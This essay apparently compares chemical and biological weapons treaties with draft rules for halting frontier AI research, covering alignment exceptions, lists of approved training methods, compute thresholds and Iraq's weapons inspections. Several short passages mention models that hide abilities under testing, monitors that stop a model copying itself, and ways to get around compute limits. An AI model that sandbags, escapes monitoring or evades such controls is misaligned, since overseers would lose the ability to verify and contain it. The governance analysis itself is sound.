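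The third project is a more efficient optimiser. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and a more efficient one gets the same result with less computation. Anyone who develops it to cut the cost of training has a forbidden purpose. An alignment team might also want it, to run more experiments. The clause should still forbid it, because the optimiser would help alignment research only in the way that cheaper electricity would, and so is not "directly related" to it. If the drafters left out "directly", almost any gain in efficiency could qualify, because alignment researchers train models by the same methods as everyone else.

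Tests for dangerous capabilities are the easiest of these projects to justify. Researchers might check whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it hides its abilities when it detects a test. Some of this work requires making a dangerous model. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) recommends retraining openly released models to be harmful, to see what an attacker could turn them into. The clause would permit this, as the CWC permits defence laboratories to make nerve agent, but the types-and-quantities test would have to keep the work small in scale.

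### How well alignment fits protective purposes

Testing, monitoring and containment are the parts of alignment research that most resemble work on gas masks. Researchers use them to protect people from a model without making it more capable. For example, a monitor that stops a model from copying itself to another computer doesn't improve the model's abilities.

Much other alignment work changes the model itself, as researchers try to train models that behave better and are often more useful. Making a better gas mask does not involve changing the gas, so the CWC's drafters did not have to decide whether improving a weapon could count as protection against it.

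Protective work also has a smaller role under the CWC than alignment research would have under an AI halt. Soldiers need gas masks only in case a state cheats. Alignment research would be needed even if everyone obeyed the ban, so the exception would have to cover a large field that many people would try to get into.

Protection is also harder to test in AI than in chemistry. A chemist can measure how much gas gets through a mask, but an alignment researcher can rarely show that a model will behave well in every situation. An official therefore can't easily tell a promising protective project from a useless one.

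*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) separates alignment from mainstream AI research by the evidence each needs. Mainstream researchers show what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment researchers have to show what it cannot be made to do, even in the worst case. A treaty could use this distinction and count a project as protective only if it looked for failures under pressure. An official could check a research plan for that more easily than for good intentions.

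Much existing alignment research might not qualify. In Navaie's pilot review of ten alignment papers, only four reported results from worst-case or adversarial tests, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers, read by one reviewer, are too few to give a reliable rate. Navaie proposes the standard to improve the field, but making it a legal requirement would probably stop many early ideas before anyone could test them.

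### Definitions by aim and by topic

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research by its aim, as the CWC defines its permitted purposes. A project belongs to the field if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The harm need not be catastrophic, so their definition covers bias, invasions of privacy, misinformation and economic harm, as well as the risk that AI systems escape human control. It includes experiments, theoretical work and proposals for governing AI.

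This would be a very wide exception to a research ban. The harms they list include the large amount of energy that developers use to train and run models. They do not discuss optimisers, but a team that designed a more efficient one to save energy would meet their definition. The specimen clause forbids that optimiser when the aim is to save money. Under an exception for all harm reduction, the same team could make it legal by stating in its proposal that the aim was to save energy.

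The definition leaves out work on whether those who hold power through AI do so legitimately, on justice for people whom AI has harmed, and on systems meant to help people flourish. A company that wanted a stronger model to cure diseases would therefore be excluded. It could then qualify by proposing to use the stronger model to supervise other AI systems, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on supervising very capable models as safety research.

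They wanted to settle who belongs in the field, so that conferences, funders and policymakers would stop treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. They were not drafting a ban. A conference that accepts one paper too many does little harm, but the same kind of mistake in a treaty could legalise a new training method.

The alternative is to list topics. The Singapore Consensus shows what a list might contain, although Bengio and colleagues wrote it to guide research and expressly not as policy. It grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and at Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. That breadth of agreement would help anyone negotiating a treaty. The document groups its topics into four areas:

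- risk assessment, such as tests that still work when a model knows it is under test;
- development of trustworthy systems, such as filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data;
- control, such as ways of monitoring an AI agent and stopping it while it runs;
- societal resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching software faster.

An official could compare a project with this list without asking about anyone's motives. But some of the topics include capabilities research. One priority is to develop AI cybersecurity abilities that favour defenders, but a model that finds flaws for defenders to fix can generally find them for attackers too. Another is to make AI agents more reliable, which the document calls "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". The section on development includes a part on "building the system". A company could truthfully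 list much of its ordinary product work under these headings.

A list of topics would also go out of date, for the reason Perry Robinson gave about lists of poisons. The 2025 edition had three main areas, and a year later the contributors added a fourth, societal resilience, after a rise in misuse and malfunctions. An outdated list would make new kinds of safety research illegal until someone revised it.

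### How broad the exception should be

The argument for a broad exception is that, under a general ban, anything the exception leaves out is illegal. Each omission therefore blocks some of the research that a halt is supposed to make time for, and nobody knows yet which line of alignment research will succeed. A university's lawyers would also tend to stop any project that might fall outside the wording, including projects that officials would have allowed.

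Harding and Kirk-Giannini add a technical reason not to limit the field to catastrophic risks. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text they learned from, so a researcher who learns to prevent the first may also learn to prevent the second. If the exception covered only catastrophic harm from future systems, that researcher would have to prove in advance that lessons from today's models would carry over to them.

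The case for a narrow exception rests on incentives. Most people who use chemicals for permitted purposes, such as farmers, have no interest in making weapons. AI companies do both alignment and capabilities research and make their money from capabilities, so they would always have a reason to describe capabilities research as alignment research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about "safety-washing", in which developers talk about safety while resisting effective rules. They think defining safety too narrowly invites this, because a company could talk about distant catastrophes and neglect present harms. Under a research ban, however, a broad definition would let such a company claim the exception for more of its research.

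Mistakes would also be harder to reverse than under the CWC, which requires its members to destroy chemical weapons and lets inspectors watch them do it. No agency can undo the publication of a cheaper way to train a model.

The CWC leaves peaceful purposes open-ended but limits protective purposes to those "directly related" to protection. An AI agreement could similarly vary its exceptions for alignment research, with a broad one for studying and testing finished models and a narrow one for new ways of training them. The training exception would be narrower because wrongly permitting a new method could undermine the halt, whereas a wrongly permitted study of an existing model would usually do little damage. The division is imperfect, since a study of a finished model can suggest how to train a better one.

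Someone would still have to interpret the list of permitted purposes. Under the CWC, this was the job of a conference open to all 193 member states, which is part of why the police exception stayed unclear for so long. For AI, an office like the Research Controls division in the MIRI drafts could do it. The office would have to rule before a project began, because a researcher who waited years for a ruling would lose most of what the exception was meant to protect.

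## Named lists beside the general ban

The purpose test determines which chemicals count as weapons, but it doesn't help inspectors decide where to look. Far more sites handle toxic chemicals than any agency could visit, so the CWC also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection.

The lists of chemicals in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* serve verification and do not define the ban. A note to the definition of a toxic chemical describes the scheduled chemicals as those "identified for the application of verification measures", and the definition of a precursor has a matching note. A chemical held to poison enemy soldiers is a weapon even if it appears in no schedule, and a scheduled chemical can be lawful if the holder has a permitted purpose and an amount suited to that purpose.

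### How the schedules work

The convention's guidelines for the schedules weigh how useful a chemical would be for weapons against how much industry needs it.

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that closely resemble those, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes nitrogen mustards and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Governments must accept special restrictions on making, keeping and transferring them, including limits on quantity, and systematic inspection.
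- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, often as precursors, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Governments declare plants that produce, process or consume them.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that could serve as weapons or precursors but that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is here. Governments declare the plants that produce these chemicals, but not those that only use them.

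Some entries name a single chemical, and others describe a whole family by its structure, occasionally with named exemptions. A family entry can cover compounds that nobody has made yet, but a chemist could still look for one that falls just outside the definition.

The schedules have some effect on what is legal, and Schedule 1 comes closest to a list of banned chemicals because of its special restrictions. But the drafters did not rely on the lists alone, even when they defined a chemical weapons production facility. The definition covers equipment for making Schedule 1 chemicals, as well as equipment for making any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned.

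### Chlorine and the Novichoks

Chlorine is not on any of the schedules. Listing it would have brought waterworks all over the world under the inspection rules, probably for little gain. An army that released it today would still be using a chemical weapon, but inspectors would have had no reason under the schedules to visit the plant that made it.

The Novichoks, a group of nerve agents, were also outside the schedules until 7 June 2020, when the lists changed for the first time since the convention entered into force 23 years earlier. The general ban had applied to these agents throughout. If the schedules had defined the ban, a state could have lawfully stockpiled Novichoks for those 23 years.

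The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) lists the dates of the changes to Schedule 1. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed one change, and Russia proposed others. The OPCW's director-general issued an evaluation of the joint proposal on 14 December 2018 and of the Russian ones on 29 January 2019. The member states approved the changes on 27 November 2019, the director-general notified governments on 10 December, and the new entries took effect 180 days later. The process took almost eighteen months from the first evaluation, not counting the time spent drafting the proposals.

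Some laboratories might already have been working with the new Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing protective equipment. The convention had no timetable for declaring such laboratories. The OPCW chose 2 October 2020, the deadline for declaring work planned for 2021, and let the laboratories keep working until then. Their reports on past work had to go back only to 7 June 2020. Governments also had to check whether their own laws needed changing.

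### What AI may find outside the schedules

The OPCW's scientific advisers think AI could make it easier to find dangerous chemicals that the schedules omit. In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), an OPCW working group of fifteen experts wrote that known chemical warfare agents have thousands of potential relatives that may be similarly lethal but "fall outside current control parameters". The group cited a study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model and generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be very toxic. These predictions are still far from a working weapon, since someone would have to make the chemical and find that it behaved as expected.

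The advisers were also concerned that software for planning chemical synthesis might find ways to make known agents from unscheduled precursors, which would leave "blind spots" in the inspection system. They recommended that the OPCW explore using such tools itself to find these gaps before others do.

The chemicals that software proposes are outside the schedules but still covered by the general ban, so faster discovery mostly creates a problem for inspectors. It also strengthens Perry Robinson's argument against closed lists, because a process that takes eighteen months to add a handful of entries will not catch up with software that can propose thousands of candidates.

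The group suggested that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs of AI misuse. One possible sign is that someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals, or new chemicals related to them, "without legitimate context". An official applying this sign would ask about purpose and would not first need to find the chemical in a schedule. The group would treat the list as a "living resource", which seems wise given how long the schedules went unchanged.

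### The approved list in the AI draft

The November 2025 agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues lists permitted methods instead of banned ones. In training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only the methods on its "AI Technique Whitelist". Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much computation in roughly a week.

Before such a run, the agency must receive all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China check on site that the code uses only approved methods. Both must agree in writing before training starts. Smaller runs are exempt from this check, although Article VIII still restricts the research behind them.

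The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has no such list. Developers would report runs of this size to the agency and could go ahead if it did not reply within 30 days. A new method would therefore be allowed if officials did not respond, whereas the second version would keep it out.

Scher and colleagues also want the list to help catch illegal research. If inspectors found a novel method in the training code, they would treat it as evidence that someone had done restricted work. This is clever because the inspectors could start from the code without establishing anyone's motives. The evidence would not be conclusive, though, since the method might have come from permitted work on small models.

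The list applies regardless of purpose. A company could use approved methods to make a model more capable, as long as it stayed under the cap on computation. An alignment team with a new way of training models to be honest would need the agency's approval before using it above 10^22 FLOP.

The requirement to use approved methods could keep the alignment team from getting its own method approved. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable models, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. The team might therefore need a large run to show that its method belongs on the list, but it could not do the run until the method was listed. One of Article IV's carve-outs might help, but the article does not state that a carve-out lifts the requirement.

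The list also applies only to training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone could discover a way to prompt an old model that makes it perform much better. A developer could use that discovery without any training that the list covers.

### Watch-lists, ban-lists and approved lists

The CWC's schedules are mainly watch-lists. Article VIII of the AI draft is more like a ban-list, although it describes categories of research rather than naming individual methods. The table compares how each type of list would work for AI research, assuming the watch-list accompanies a general ban by purpose.

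| Type of list | A new method that is not on it | Cost to harmless research | Need for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-list | Legal or illegal according to its purpose, but with no routine declaration | Declarations and inspections for listed methods | Moderate: a delay leaves inspectors without information |
| Ban-list | Legal | Listed methods are lost to everyone, including alignment researchers | Urgent: a dangerous method stays legal until officials add it |
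| Approved list | Forbidden | Every new method has to wait for approval | Urgent for researchers: a delay holds up useful work |

An approved list is better when a mistake would be irreversible, because a dangerous new method stays forbidden even if officials overlook it. It also avoids the weakness of a ban-list, which is that officials have to predict which inventions will matter. But with an approved list they have to examine every useful invention, and most AI research consists of trying things that nobody has tried before.

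They would also have to decide what counts as a new method. Training methods lack the natural boundaries that usually let a chemist tell one compound from another. A team might change the order of the training data or combine two approved techniques, and either could be a trivial adjustment or a real advance. The Scher draft allows the agency to approve a set of small modifications in advance, but it has no rule for deciding which modifications are small. Broad entries on the list would allow capability gains, while narrow ones would require researchers to return to the agency often for approval. AI systems that write and test their own variations on training code would make these problems worse.

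A watch-list would burden researchers much less. A list placed beside the specimen clause might include new optimisers, methods for training across many sites, and projects in which an AI system modifies the code used to train its successor. Teams working on these would declare them and accept inspections, but an alignment team could continue if its purpose and its use of computation were acceptable. The arrangement would depend on inspectors being able to recognise a false purpose.

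An AI watch-list could not use the CWC's criteria unchanged. The CWC's schedules place lighter controls on chemicals that industry uses in bulk, which works because most of those chemicals go into ordinary products. In AI, the methods that raise capabilities most are likely to be the ones that companies use most, so lighter controls on common methods would apply the least scrutiny to the methods that most need it.

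The best arrangement probably combines a ban by purpose for all AI research, a watch-list to direct inspections, and an approved list only for the largest training runs. A small team could then try a new alignment method without first getting it onto the approved list. The rules for large runs would be stricter than the CWC's, because an inspector who misjudged a company's purpose might not be able to correct the mistake.

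### How quickly officials could change the lists

States can change the CWC's schedules without the ratification that an amendment to the main text requires. The director-general evaluates a proposal and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the matter goes to the conference of all the members, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after notification, and there is no faster procedure for emergencies.

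The AI drafts let the agency head make urgent changes that expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, this power covers the limits on training computation, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The council would first seek consensus, and after 24 hours it could decide by a majority of the members voting. The November text keeps the thirty-day limit but gives the United States and China a veto over any extension.

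AI officials would need something like this speed. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about fivefold in eighteen months, the time it took to list the Novichoks. A ban-list that changed as slowly as the schedules would be out of date most of the time. The CWC can work with slow lists because the general ban covers whatever they miss.

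The emergency power in the November text does not mention the approved list. If a listed method turned out to be dangerous, the agency could still act quickly by redrawing the boundaries of restricted research, or by pausing a whole class of training runs when monitoring showed worrying results. But it has no comparably fast way to add a promising alignment method to the list. The method would have to go through the ordinary procedure, which has no deadline and which either the United States or China could block. The drafters could fix much of this by letting the agency list an alignment method provisionally, for a fixed number of monitored runs, while it decided whether to approve the method for everyone.

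## The test of types and quantities

Anyone can claim a permitted purpose, so both conventions test the claim against the types and quantities of material involved, which an outsider can measure. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs only a little nerve agent. If inspectors found fifty tonnes there, they could reject the stated purpose without knowing what anyone intended.

The general test in Article II of the CWC sets no numerical limits, because the acceptable quantity of a chemical depends on its use. Fifty tonnes of chlorine, for example, would be unremarkable at a large waterworks. The drafters could set limits that apply everywhere for the chemicals in Schedule 1, because these have little or no peaceful use.

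### The limits on Schedule 1 chemicals

The figures are in Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces. A state may make, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may not do so for industry or farming, the purposes that justify most holdings of other chemicals.

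| Where | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year |
| One small-scale facility | All four | No reaction vessel above 100 litres, and no more than 500 litres in total for vessels above 5 litres |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each |
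| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each, with no declaration or inspection |

The one-tonne limit is the same for every state, whatever its size. Amounts below the limit must still be "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for the purpose. A state that kept 900 kg of sarin for a research programme that used 2 kg a year would therefore break the rule.

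The limits on reaction vessels restrict how much a facility could make after an inspection. A large plant might hold only a few kilograms when inspectors visit but could make tonnes soon after they leave. The small-scale facility must therefore work in small batches, with equipment that is not set up for continuous production.

These limits work because research needs far less poison than war, as the League's committee noted in 1932. An army that fires gas shells uses up its agent and has to replace it. The difference is so large that the drafters could set the limits almost anywhere between what a laboratory needs and what an army needs. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, so the limits do more to prevent chemical warfare than to prevent murder.

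The drafters placed few requirements on scientists working with small quantities. A hospital laboratory that makes 50 g of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year has nothing to declare. States normally have to give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but they may give notice on the day of the transfer if they are sending 5 mg or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes.

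Protective work gets no such exemption. A state that makes even one gram of nerve agent to test gas masks has to do so at an approved and declared facility, presumably because a defence laboratory's work looks most like a weapons programme. In the specimen clause for AI, alignment research falls under protective purposes, so a close copy of the CWC would place it under stricter oversight than other permitted work.

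The BWC has no comparable figures. A limit in grams would mean little because germs multiply, and one vial of anthrax bacteria could be enough to start production in a factory. When UN inspectors investigated Iraq's biological programme in the 1990s, some of their best evidence came from measuring quantities of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria.

### Growth medium in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission had to find and eliminate Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq insisted that it had none and admitted only to a small military research programme, whose ten staff had written ten papers. Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient called growth medium. In autumn 1994, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, the commission tried to match the amount of medium Iraq had bought against the amount Iraq could account for.

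According to the commission's April 1995 report (United Nations, 1995), a government purchasing office had imported nearly 39,000 kg of medium in 1988. Iraq said this was for hospitals, which use medium to diagnose infections. But Iraq also declared that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year. The shipment would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

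The type of medium was wrong for hospitals too. The office had bought large amounts of only a few kinds, which suited the production of anthrax and botulinum but did not include the kinds that hospitals use most. The medium also came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals normally buy packs of 0.1 to 1 kg because medium spoils quickly once opened.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but the commission had evidence of more large packages bought in 1989 and 1990, and the health ministry had ordered small packs for its hospitals throughout. About 17 tonnes of the medium had disappeared. Iraq said that the medium had gone to hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it after the war, along with all the paperwork. Iraq had earlier produced documents to show the deliveries, but then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

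Even so, the commission concluded only that there was a "high risk" Iraq had bought the medium for weapons and used part of it. Iraq denied everything until 1 July 1995, when it admitted to an offensive programme but still said it had put no germs into weapons. In August, General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods, left for Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

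The growth medium discredited Iraq's explanation and showed the inspectors what to question, but they needed more than fifty interviews and a defection to uncover the rest. Iraq also learned from the comparison. The inspectors strongly suspected that, in its July account, it had adjusted the figures for agent production and medium use to make the missing tonnes seem accounted for.

The comparison worked because bacteria cannot grow without growth medium, and because the inspectors knew roughly how much of it hospitals needed. The medium is harmless and neither convention restricts it, but a large quantity was evidence because a weapons programme would need much more than a hospital.

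### Computation as the quantity

Computation is the closest equivalent in AI. Researchers need chips to train models, and stronger models generally need more of them. The November 2025 agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues sets four limits:

- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
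- Anyone with a cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents must keep it in a declared facility.

The second limit exists because dozens of models already exceed the third. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they can try to stop people from improving them much.

The draft treaty's figures are strict compared with those in similar proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, including the draft treaty. Four set thresholds, and the three besides the draft treaty would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. But *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges in a footnote that 16 H100s is twice the number that the accompanying book called clearly safe.

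A run's duration is its total number of operations divided by the speed of the chips. One H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, so sixteen have a peak speed of about 1.58 × 10^16. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 percent of the peak, the sixteen perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, and a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

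| Size of run | Eight H100s | Sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Under 4 days | Under 2 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 37 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They assume 50 percent utilisation and a less precise number format, in which the chips run about twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, a small group with undeclared chips could reach the monitored level fairly easily but would need about two years or more to reach the banned one.

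The ban at 10^24 FLOP corresponds to the CWC's one-tonne limit, the free zone below 10^22 FLOP to the 100 g limit for laboratories, and the limit on chips to the limit on reaction vessels. But the one-tonne limit applies to a country's total, while the FLOP limits apply to each run separately. Eight H100s running all year could carry out a hundred experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, and nobody would have to report any of them. A limit on total FLOP per month or year would be closer to the CWC's.

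The CWC requires the amount to fit the stated purpose as well as stay under a ceiling. Suppose a team declares that it will test a finished model for deception and expects to use 10^20 FLOP. If records then show that it used 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 200 times as much, the excess is proportionally about the same as Iraq's, and the team would have to explain it.

It is hard to know what a project ought to need. Iraq's hospitals ran the same kinds of test year after year, but alignment researchers keep trying new things, and some have good reasons to use a lot of computation. Officials could probably learn how much computation a standard set of safety tests normally uses after a few dozen laboratories had run it, but they would have no such record for a new way of training models to be honest.

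### What small experiments have produced

The CWC can leave alone laboratories that make less than 100 g of agent because that amount can't do much military harm. Whether an AI agreement can also leave small experiments alone depends on what researchers can discover with them.

Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the November draft. The study covers 36 innovations in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Each innovation was used in one of two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or inspired something that was. For each one, Barnett added up the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded how fast the hardware was.

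About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2 (around 10^21 FLOP). Eight H100s can perform that computation in under four days. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable", because no known method could reliably find all such clusters.

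The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips of the time. A single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could repeat them in a little over a day.

In Barnett's full table, 24 of the 36 innovations each used less than 10^22 FLOP across all their published experiments, so none of the training runs would have been large enough to need approval under the draft agreement. Nine of the 24 used a negligible amount. Most of the nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

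The limit on chips would have affected a different group, the eight innovations that used more than 16 H100-equivalents. Barnett classes seven of them as techniques for large-scale training. Such techniques mostly help with runs so big that the agreement would ban them anyway.

The study may understate the computation that discovery requires. It counts only published experiments, leaving out failed ones, the earlier work that researchers built on, and later tests on larger models. The table also lacks hardware figures for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that used the most computation, so the estimated share that eight H100s could have produced may be too high.

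Other limits of the study, however, could make it overstate how much computation research needs. Many of these researchers had plenty of computation and little reason to save it. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. The study also leaves out post-training, which has generally needed less computation.

The exemption for small experiments would not work even after a large correction. If failed attempts had multiplied the computation behind every innovation by ten, half of the innovations would still have taken no more than about 10^22 FLOP, which eight H100s can do in 37 days. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow the development of better methods dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

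This could change, because the computation used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. But some of the growth probably comes from laboratories using the chips they have, and that part does not show that new ideas need so much computation.

### Whether ideas need testing at scale

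But Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly in larger ones. If so, a researcher who wanted to advance frontier AI would need more chips and would be easier to catch.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues provide good evidence for this view in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made less than a tenfold difference, even including the switch to the transformer itself.

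They then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023, gives the transformer an advantage of about 350 times.

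Another gain that depends on scale came from the "Chinchilla" rule, which tells developers how to divide computation between a larger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, of the progress they could explain, the transformer and this rule account for 88 percent, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on computation could make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. Some methods might look worse than existing ones until someone tried them on a large model.

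Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 350 is a long extrapolation. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. But the general finding is plausible, and if it holds, a cap on computation would hinder illegal research more than Barnett's figures suggest.

This is of limited help to the draft agreement. The 350-fold advantage is an estimate for a level of compute close to the 10^22 FLOP that the draft leaves unmonitored, and someone with sixteen H100s could test an idea at that level in 18 days. Researchers also noticed the gain from the transformer at a much smaller scale. Of the two big gains, only the Chinchilla rule took a lot of compute to find. Its experiments used about 10^23 FLOP in total, by Barnett's count, which would take sixteen H100s six months.

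A cap might also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests that methods may have favoured large models because developers were building ever larger ones. If the largest legal model were small, researchers would presumably look for methods that suit small models, which they could test on the chips they had.

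The same paper includes an extreme case that is more favourable to caps, in which better algorithms bring no benefit until someone has enough computation to exploit them. A government that prevented large training runs could then tolerate missing many illegal discoveries. Nobody outside the companies knows how realistic this case is, because the companies have not disclosed how much a shortage of computation slows their research.

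### Why the test is weaker for AI

Nerve agent does not multiply, so if a laboratory makes 90 g a year, the most anyone can steal or misuse is about 90 g. A thousand such laboratories would make 90 kg. A small AI experiment, however, can produce a method that anyone can copy and use on any number of chips, so the amount of computation used to find the method doesn't limit the harm it could do.

Chemists can make discoveries with small amounts too. One who worked with less than 100 g a year might find an easier way to make sarin. But the sarin would be no more potent, so an army would still need tonnes of it and would still run into the limits on quantity. A more potent poison would reduce the amount needed, but chemists seldom find one that is much more potent.

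A better training method reduces the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer. After another invention that saved as much, a model that used to take sixteen H100s five years to train would take them about eight months. Officials would have to cut every threshold by the same factor to keep the same protection, and they could do so only if they knew about the invention.

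Small gains also build on one another, though the total is less than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even so, several teams that each stayed within the limits could together produce a large improvement.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways around a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training. Developers can also train a model to imitate a stronger one, or give a model more computation when it answers questions, which does not count as training. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that using dangerous amounts of computation to answer questions may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already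 be watching. But it agrees with Scher and colleagues that a halt, at least one lasting more than a few months, would probably also need restrictions on research.

An AI agreement can use quantity to catch people who scale up a method, as the CWC uses it to catch people who build up a stockpile. But the agreement should not copy the CWC's exemption for very small amounts, because a ban on capabilities research would have to cover even an experiment on one chip, though officials would be unlikely to find it.

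### What "type" could add

In Iraq, the type of item bought was as revealing as the amount. The same purchasing office had bought a spray dryer in 1989, supposedly to make pesticide from bacteria. This one machine made the inspectors suspicious because it could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, which, according to the United Nations, are suitable for spreading germs as a weapon but not for making such pesticides.

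In AI, an equivalent sign might be whether a project changes a model's weights, or parameters. A team that says it is testing a finished model has no obvious reason to alter it, so a long training run would not fit the claim. But some tests require training, as when researchers retrain a model to see whether an attacker could make it dangerous. An AI system can also design a better successor without changing its own weights, so unchanged weights would prove little.

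A new training method is probably a better sign, and Scher and colleagues would already treat it as evidence of illegal research. Most work on testing and monitoring can use standard methods, so a novel optimiser in such a project would be as odd as a 100 kg drum in a hospital, however small the training run. This sign would not help with teams whose declared purpose is to find better ways of training models to behave, because they would use new methods all the time. The inspector would have to ask what those methods were for.

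Inspectors could also look at what the researchers measured. Researchers who want a more efficient training method will usually train a series of increasingly large models and record how much computation each needs to reach a given performance, while those who want a safer model will record how often it lies or disobeys its instructions. A dishonest team could add safety tests for show, but it could not easily leave out the efficiency measurements, because without them it would not know whether its method worked.

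Research with a legitimate purpose sometimes requires the same measurements as capabilities research. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of models and compared the efficiency of different designs, which is what an inspector would expect capabilities researchers to do. They wanted to find out where past progress had come from, which governments would need to know to decide where to set a cap.

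## Permitted research that produces what the ban is meant to prevent

A purpose test works badly when honest researchers with a permitted purpose produce what a ban is meant to prevent. The weapons conventions largely avoid this problem because they regulate weapons and don't forbid research as such. The CWC and BWC prohibit nearly the same activities, from developing weapons to keeping them.

### Why the conventions leave research out

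Britain put forward its draft of the BWC in 1969. The minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that it would ban producing and possessing biological agents as well as using them (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped from the Draft Biological* (Walker, 2012) records that the draft referred to research at one stage but that the reference was later removed. The final text came from a Soviet redraft of March 1971. Another minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that the main difference from the British version concerned the use of biological weapons and how to investigate complaints about it, and he did not mention research (Hansard, 1971).

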